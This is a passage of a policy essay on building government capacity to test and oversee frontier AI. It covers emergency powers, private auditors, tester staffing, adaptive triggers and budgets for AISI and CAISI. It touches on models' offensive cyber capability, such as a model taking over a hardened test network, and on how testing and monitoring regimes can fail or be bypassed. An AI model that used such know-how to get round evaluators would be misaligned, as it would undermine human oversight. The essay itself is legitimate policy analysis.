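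There is still a case for some immediate limits. A government can't run a good licensing system without specialists, but it doesn't need hundreds of them to hold a narrow emergency power to stop a model while they examine it. Winter and Bullock leave such powers out of their programme, so if a serious danger appeared before their new institutions were ready, ministers would have to improvise again.

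### Could the government abuse what it builds?

Winter and Bullock left out wider emergency powers because they take this objection seriously. A government that can restrict any model could use the threat to punish critics, reward friendly companies or stay in office. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials used powers meant for emergencies and foreign enemies against an American company during a contract negotiation.

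The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that secret control has already begun. Two weeks after the June shutdown, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for frontier models but refused to publish it. The think tank imagines a president secretly giving one party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested, though it doesn't say that either has happened.

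Government demands on AI companies could also grow. The James Madison Institute says a government that now asks for guardrails against cyber weapons could later ask a company to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy.

Winter and Bullock prefer measures that help a government protect people without making it much easier to threaten them. Cyber defences and tested backups fit that description, but model testing fits it less well, because a team that can get a model to break into a practice network has learned something about breaking into real ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, became AISI's interim director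 in 2025. Such appointments bring in valuable skills but make it harder to assure the public that testing and spying are separate.

A related objection concerns democracy. An agency can update a rule much faster than a legislature can, partly because fewer people get a say. Winter and Bullock accept this, but argue that an unprepared government would act even less democratically in a crisis, perhaps by taking over AI development in secret. The June order partly supports their argument, since officials gave Anthropic no details of their security concern. But the public may get little say in calmer times too. The experts in Ojanen and colleagues' study called citizen participation desirable but ranked it last among their priorities.

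Rasser would limit abuse by writing an emergency power into law. Officials would have 72 hours to check a credible, acute threat and could then impose a temporary order. Companies could challenge the order in court, and it would lapse unless officials published an independently validated finding within 30 days. The remedy would have to fit the problem, so a narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

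A new law can't guarantee that an agency will stay independent. Rasser wants fixed terms for its leaders, but a reader commenting on Bullock's essay noted that the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. So the objection remains strong against new powers, even well-drafted ones. It is much weaker against hiring people and securing systems. The lack of a proper law also didn't restrain the government in June.

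### Could private bodies do the work?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued that AI governance should depend on private arrangements at least as much as on laws. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to supervise AI companies. In both proposals, as Winter and Bullock describe them, the government licenses the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of one that performs badly. Private regulators could pay market salaries, adopt new tools quickly and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Several bills would set up similar systems under the name "independent verification organisations".

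Companies may choose the most lenient private regulator, so a government office has to check the regulators' work. Suppose a private regulator approves 40 models, four of which are dangerous, and the office retests a random sample. If it retests four models, it has about a 36 per cent chance of catching at least one of the dangerous ones. For a 95 per cent chance, it must retest about 20, even if its tests never miss a dangerous model. Private regulators would spare the government some work, but it would still need a capable testing team.

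Private bodies also can't force a company to cooperate, and they lack some of the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The United States is about to try a weak version of private governance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord with the White House, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies will choose their own auditors, and no licensing office will review their choices. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up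 with frontier AI development?*, points out that the auditors' methods also lag behind the systems they check.

Ball, Hadfield and Clark are probably right that private bodies can do much of the routine checking. But their proposals all need a competent public office, so they are better read as advice on using state capacity than as an objection to building it.

### What else could the experts do?

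Rasser describes $84 million a year for a well-equipped CAISI as trivial, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The comparison is reasonable for the budget, but it leaves out staffing, because Congress can't create more experienced AI security specialists by appropriating money.

Suppose a government can recruit 60 of these specialists. As testers, the first 20 would each prevent £1 million of harm a year, the next 20 £400,000 each, and the last 20 only £100,000 each, because the most important tests would already have enough staff. A specialist working on hospital cyber security would prevent £300,000 a year. The government should then employ 40 as testers and send 20 to the hospitals. Employing all 60 as testers would prevent £4 million less harm a year, even though each would be doing useful work.

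Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more top specialists than they currently need, as a reserve for emergencies. In this example, the reserve would be the last 20 testers, and hospitals would bear the cost. Recruiting from AI companies doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a safety researcher who leaves a company for AISI stops making that company's models safer.

Political effort is scarce too. Winter and Bullock would also devote an almost unlimited amount of it, but a minister who uses up a year's goodwill on a testing institute may have none left for a licensing bill. This objection doesn't rule out a small programme whose first hires are very valuable, but it gets stronger with each specialist the government adds.

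### Could visible preparation make people complacent?

A government with a famous testing institute may look as if it has AI under control, so voters could stop worrying, ministers could postpone difficult laws, and companies could advertise that officials had examined their models. Rasser presents certification as a selling point that would make foreign governments choose American AI. But if buyers treat a certificate as proof of safety, a company has less reason to look for dangers that the official tests don't cover.

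Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and government tests catch half of these flaws in time for developers to fix them, cutting the share of released models with a flaw from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If developers then relaxed their own checks until one model in five had a flaw, the share would rise back to 10 per cent. The public would feel safer than it did before government testing began, even though it was no safer.

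So far, testing seems to have increased the pressure on developers, because AISI's letter to the Prime Minister and its Zero Energy results both made the danger look more urgent. Americans don't seem reassured either. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 per cent wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

Testers who can't publish bad news are a greater danger. In June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from releasing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Companies and officials could still say that CAISI had tested a model, but outsiders couldn't see what it had found. Every public statement that a government has tested a model should therefore include what the tests didn't cover and whether the testers had concerns.

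### Does unused capacity decay?

A testing team hired for a future emergency may not be there when the emergency comes. If a quarter of its specialists leave each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than a third remain after four years. Those who stay may have learned to test models that are no longer in use. Backups, response plans and dependency maps also go out of date, but a government may not notice until it needs them.

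Politics makes this worse. Bullock told Transformer that AI policy may change in short bursts separated by long lulls, and expects sudden interest in strengthening CAISI after something frightening happens. Agencies that depend on such bursts hire hurriedly after a scare and lose staff when attention fades.

The best way for specialists to keep their skills is to spend most of their time checking the AI that tax offices and hospitals already use. That work will also justify their salaries even if no emergency comes. Maintaining the team still adds to the cost of preparation. If building it costs £20 million and keeping it good costs £15 million a year, the total over ten years is £170 million, and a minister who announces only the £20 million is misleading the public.

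### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of the argument is about facts that governments could observe over the next few years. For each objection, the table lists the capability it affects most and the evidence that would strengthen or weaken it.

| Objection | Capability most affected | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators act too early | Skilled regulators | Agencies with more experts ban products after finding little harm | Their experts find narrower remedies |
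| Limits come too late | Independent testing | Testers find a serious danger and nobody can act | Developers fix serious dangers before release without compulsion |
| The state abuses its power | Skilled regulators | Officials attach secret or political conditions to a release | Officials publish their reasons and obey courts that overrule them |
| Private bodies could do it | Independent testing | Private auditors delay unsafe releases and keep their contracts | Companies replace strict auditors with lenient ones |
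| Experts have other uses | Cyber resilience, which needs the same people | AISI recruits mainly from other public services | Most recruits come from abroad or from unrelated industry jobs |
| Preparation gives false assurance | Independent testing | Ministers cite tests as a reason to avoid legislation | Test results lead to stronger safeguards |
| Capacity decays | Learning from incidents, especially through exercises | Teams respond more slowly at each exercise | Teams keep finding problems in routine work |

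Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Two ministers might agree that strict licensing would delay useful medicines by two years and lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. One might think the delay well worth accepting, while the other might refuse to make today's patients wait in order to prevent something that would probably never happen. They might also disagree about whether to trust a powerful state more than a few powerful companies. A testing institute could improve their estimates of the delay and the danger, but it couldn't settle which of these risks a country should accept.

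## How much should be built, and in what order?

A government should build a small core of each capability now, start early on anything that takes years, and make larger spending depend on agreed signs that AI is advancing. People who disagree about how AI will develop can all support the core, because its staff would have useful work whoever is right, but they can't decide its final size without a forecast.

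The House committee that backed the CAISI bill in June 2026 put off deciding how much money the centre should get. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, asked to raise the centre's funding from $20 million a year to $100 million, then withdrew the request, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much it needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire.

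### The first tester and the thousandth

The number of testers a government needs depends on how many models it has to test and how long each one takes. The figures below are invented and based on each tester spending 40 weeks a year on tests.

| Future | Models to test each year | Weeks of work per model | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Steady | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

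The next tester is worth hiring if:

chance that there is work for them × harm they would prevent > cost

Suppose a tester costs £200,000 a year and prevents £1 million of harm when there is work to do. Hiring that tester is worthwhile only if the chance of there being work exceeds 20 per cent. The first ten testers are clearly worth hiring because they would be busy in every future. The next 50 are worth hiring if the steady and fast futures together are more than 20 per cent likely, which few people would now dispute. The other 940 are worth hiring only if the fast future alone is more than 20 per cent likely. Two ministers who put the chance of the fast future at 10 and 30 per cent could therefore agree on hiring 60 testers but disagree about whether to spend another £188 million a year on the rest.

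They would also have to agree on how much harm each tester would prevent. If it were £10 million in the fast future, a 2 per cent chance of that future would be enough to justify all 1,000 testers. But AI tools might do much of the testing by then, in which case the government would need fewer people.

### What to start now and what can wait

| When to start | Spending | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now, because it pays now | Offline backups, fixes for critical flaws, dependency maps, a core of testers | It reduces losses that already happen |
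| Now, because it takes years | Security clearances, legal powers for investigators, replacing the most exposed old systems | Extra money can't make up for a late start |
| After a signal | Hundreds more testers, very large domestic computing, strict licensing | It is wasteful or harmful if progress stalls |

CNAS, like Winter and Bullock, argues against waiting because effective protection takes time to develop. That is a good argument for the middle row of the table, but not for building everything at once.

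Many slow projects have a cheap first stage. Suppose a secure centre for testing models takes 12 months and £2 million to design and approve, then 18 months and £60 million to build. If the government designs and approves it now, the centre can open 18 months after a warning instead of 30. If the warning never comes, the government has spent only the £2 million and whatever it takes to update the design occasionally. Drafting laws and making agreements with suppliers in advance saves time in the same way.

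### A plan that changes on agreed signals

Dynamic adaptive planning is a method for deciding in advance how a plan will change. It has four parts:

1. The base plan is what the government does from the first day.
2. Signposts are indicators that officials watch over time. They choose them by asking which assumptions would make the base plan fail if they turned out to be wrong.
3. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which an agreed action begins.
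4. The actions are steps that ministers have already approved and funded.

With an adaptive plan, ministers argue about how to respond to bad news before it arrives, when nobody knows which side the evidence will favour. If they only promise to keep a policy under review, they have that argument afterwards.

An evaluation unit might start with 60 testers and cost £12 million a year. Its base plan assumes that well-secured networks can resist attacks by the best models, and that attackers get similar models only after a useful delay. The unit could monitor whether both assumptions still hold and whether it has become too big.

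| Signpost | Trigger | What it releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the best model takes over a hardened test network without help | Five out of ten | £5 million for a harder test with active defenders; 30 testers from a vetted reserve; urgent checks of critical systems |
| Months by which open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks | Midpoint of the estimate below four | £20 million to disconnect or protect exposed old systems |
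| Months since any model set a new record on the unit's tests | 18 | A hiring freeze; 20 testers move to sector regulators |

The Zero Energy results of 1 December 2026 would have set off the first trigger, but the second would not have gone off yet. The AI Security Institute's latest estimate of the lag has a midpoint of 5.5 months, down from eight through most of 2025. Another fall of the same size would take it to three months.

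Triggers can also give false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would still succeed in at least five out of ten runs about 8 per cent of the time. If the unit tested 30 such models in a year, it would have a 91 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring the model to reach five successes again in a second batch of ten runs would cut this to about 17 per cent, and the unit would still catch about nine in ten models that succeed 70 per cent of the time. At the median price AISI reported, the ten extra runs would cost less than $2,000.

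The unit would also have an incentive to report alarming results, because they would bring it more money and staff. Somebody outside it, such as the national auditor, should confirm that a trigger has been met. The action should then begin automatically unless a minister publishes a reason for stopping it. Otherwise ministers could ignore a trigger as easily as any other warning.

### When the trigger comes too late

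A trigger is useful only if:

time from trigger to harm > time to confirm + time to decide + time to act

If open-weight models keep trailing closed models by four to seven months, a model able to take over a network like Zero Energy could become available to anyone between April and July 2027. This could happen sooner, because the lag is measured from the closed model's release, not from AISI's test.

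Suppose officials need two weeks to confirm the result, ministers take six to decide what to do, and departments need 16 to carry it out. That adds up to 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, so the government has roughly an even chance of being late. Approving the action beforehand would save most of the six weeks ministers need to decide.

Some responses are far too slow for this trigger. If recruiting a tester takes three months and clearance takes another six to 18, a tester hired in response to the December result would start secret work between September 2027 and September 2028. Fixing internet-facing servers within eight days would be in time. A trigger should therefore start only actions that can be completed in the time left, and slower ones belong in the base plan.

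The government can gain time by choosing an earlier signpost. A trigger set at the level Claude Mythos Preview reached on AISI's easier network in April 2026 would have given departments 12 to 15 months before the open-weight models were due. An earlier trigger would also cause more false alarms, so the government should start with cheap actions, such as vetting a reserve of testers.

Even an early signpost may fail if a company uses a dangerous model internally for months before any outside tester sees it, so the base plan has to include enough backups and manual fallbacks to cope with a danger that comes without warning.

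### Public budgets and private money

Britain has spent the most on testing. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). For 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research, including CAISI's funding, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks American public spending.

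| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical staff in October 2026 | £100 million at its launch in 2023; £120 million more announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI | Roughly 30 in June 2026 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026; about $15 million including a loan |
| AI Office | 71 in its two enforcement units in summer 2026; about 40 more posts planned for 2027 | Comes from the European Commission's budget |

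The Treasury did not say how many years AISI's new money covers. At £200,000 per tester per year, £120 million would pay for 600 people for one year or 150 people for four.

These sums are small compared with the AI industry's revenue and spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, so they earn the equivalent of CAISI's $10 million in under an hour and AISI's extra £120 million in about 14 hours. Revenue isn't the same as spending, but a single $1 billion training run would cost about six times AISI's extra funding.

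The gap helps explain why governments can't win a bidding war for staff. It doesn't show that they spend too little on testing, because testing a model costs far less than building one. The three public bodies also do different jobs. The AI Office has to check whether companies obey the law, while AISI mainly does research and testing.

A better way to set a budget is to list the tasks and estimate the cost of each. The Institute for Progress did this and estimated that CAISI needs about $11 million more a year for its most important work, regardless of what the companies spend.

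### Measuring readiness

Budgets and headcounts show what a government puts in, but ministers also need to know how quickly and how well it can act. Five indicators would cover most of the capabilities.

| Measure | Unit | Closest public figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate a new model | Days from access to report | No regular figure | Testers can finish sooner by testing less |
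| Time to fix a critical flaw | Days from discovery to repair | Britain: eight days, down from 50, for weaknesses found by its central monitoring service | A low average can hide a few very old flaws |
| Critical services mapped | Per cent | No regular figure | An old map counts as much as a new one |
| Time to switch supplier | Days in a real or practice switch | The Pentagon: about seven months to replace Claude | Departments may practise on their easiest service |
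| Incident recommendations carried out | Per cent within a year | None for AI; the American air accident board tracks its own | Investigators may recommend only easy changes |

The British figure comes from a minister's announcement, and the Pentagon figure comes from a single dispute. None of the three governments appears to publish all five measures regularly for AI.

A testing unit's speed matters most relative to the time it has. If a company gives testers access 14 days before a model's public release and they need 30 days, their report arrives 16 days after the release. Ministers could pay for more testers or ask for earlier access, but they first need to know how long the delay is.

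An average repair time can hide a flaw that stays open for months. If a department fixes 99 flaws in five days each and leaves one open for 305 days, its average is eight days, but an attacker needs only the one that stayed open. The department should publish the age of its oldest critical flaw alongside the average, without naming the system.

### Are the national plans in the right order?

Britain has started with AI adoption and economic growth. In July 2026 Burnham created an AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce will lead AI adoption across the public sector, with a remit to transform public services and promote growth. The government modelled it on the Covid Vaccines Taskforce, but it has no single goal as easy to measure as the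 number of vaccine doses.

If departments adopt AI before anyone maps their suppliers, each new contract adds a dependency that officials will have to trace later. The taskforce could avoid this by making an entry in the dependency map a condition of every new purchase. An entry for a critical service would cost about £5,000, based on the ten days of staff time assumed earlier.

The government also moved responsibility for AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which houses the taskforce. This gives AISI's scientists more direct access to the Prime Minister. But the same office now promotes AI and oversees the scientists who warn about it, so AISI needs a clear right to publish results that might slow adoption.

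The measures Britain announced on 12 October were in a more sensible order. They included money for the search for code flaws, which helps immediately, and early work on AI incidents. The Cabinet Office called them first steps. Near-miss reporting will probably take longest because it may need a new law, so ministers should settle its details soon.

The security part of the Treasury's October package adds up to £415 million:

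- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents in defence

Most of these investments would be useful in several futures, especially disease surveillance. The flaw-finding centre could easily be built too early. If it finds 200 flaws a month and organisations can repair only 150, they will have 600 unrepaired flaws after a year. The government should therefore make sure organisations have enough engineers to repair flaws before it speeds up the search.

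The AI Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, twice its public funding. The credits are a cheap way to start, but the lab could become dependent on two companies whose models AISI tests. The security list contains no specific funding for sector regulators, dependency maps or an independent incident investigator.

Outside advisers are still pressing the government to prepare. In December, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, which covers how Burnham's government can manage the risks of AI.

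The United States has set up a coordinating body before securing the staff it needs. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

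The task force has moved quickly since. It had formally adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and by the next day it had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If its 120-day clock started with the charter, the deadline will fall in mid-February 2027. A deadline is useful, but someone also has to be able to analyse the incident reports.

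CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it is tiny and still had no permanent leader in November, as ABC News noted. It is also unclear who runs it. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre.

CAISI can't easily plan its hiring for 2027 either. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress had not settled science agencies' budgets when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* appeared in November. Congress could start with the $26 million the Institute for Progress recommends for the centre's most important work, and tie further increases to published triggers.
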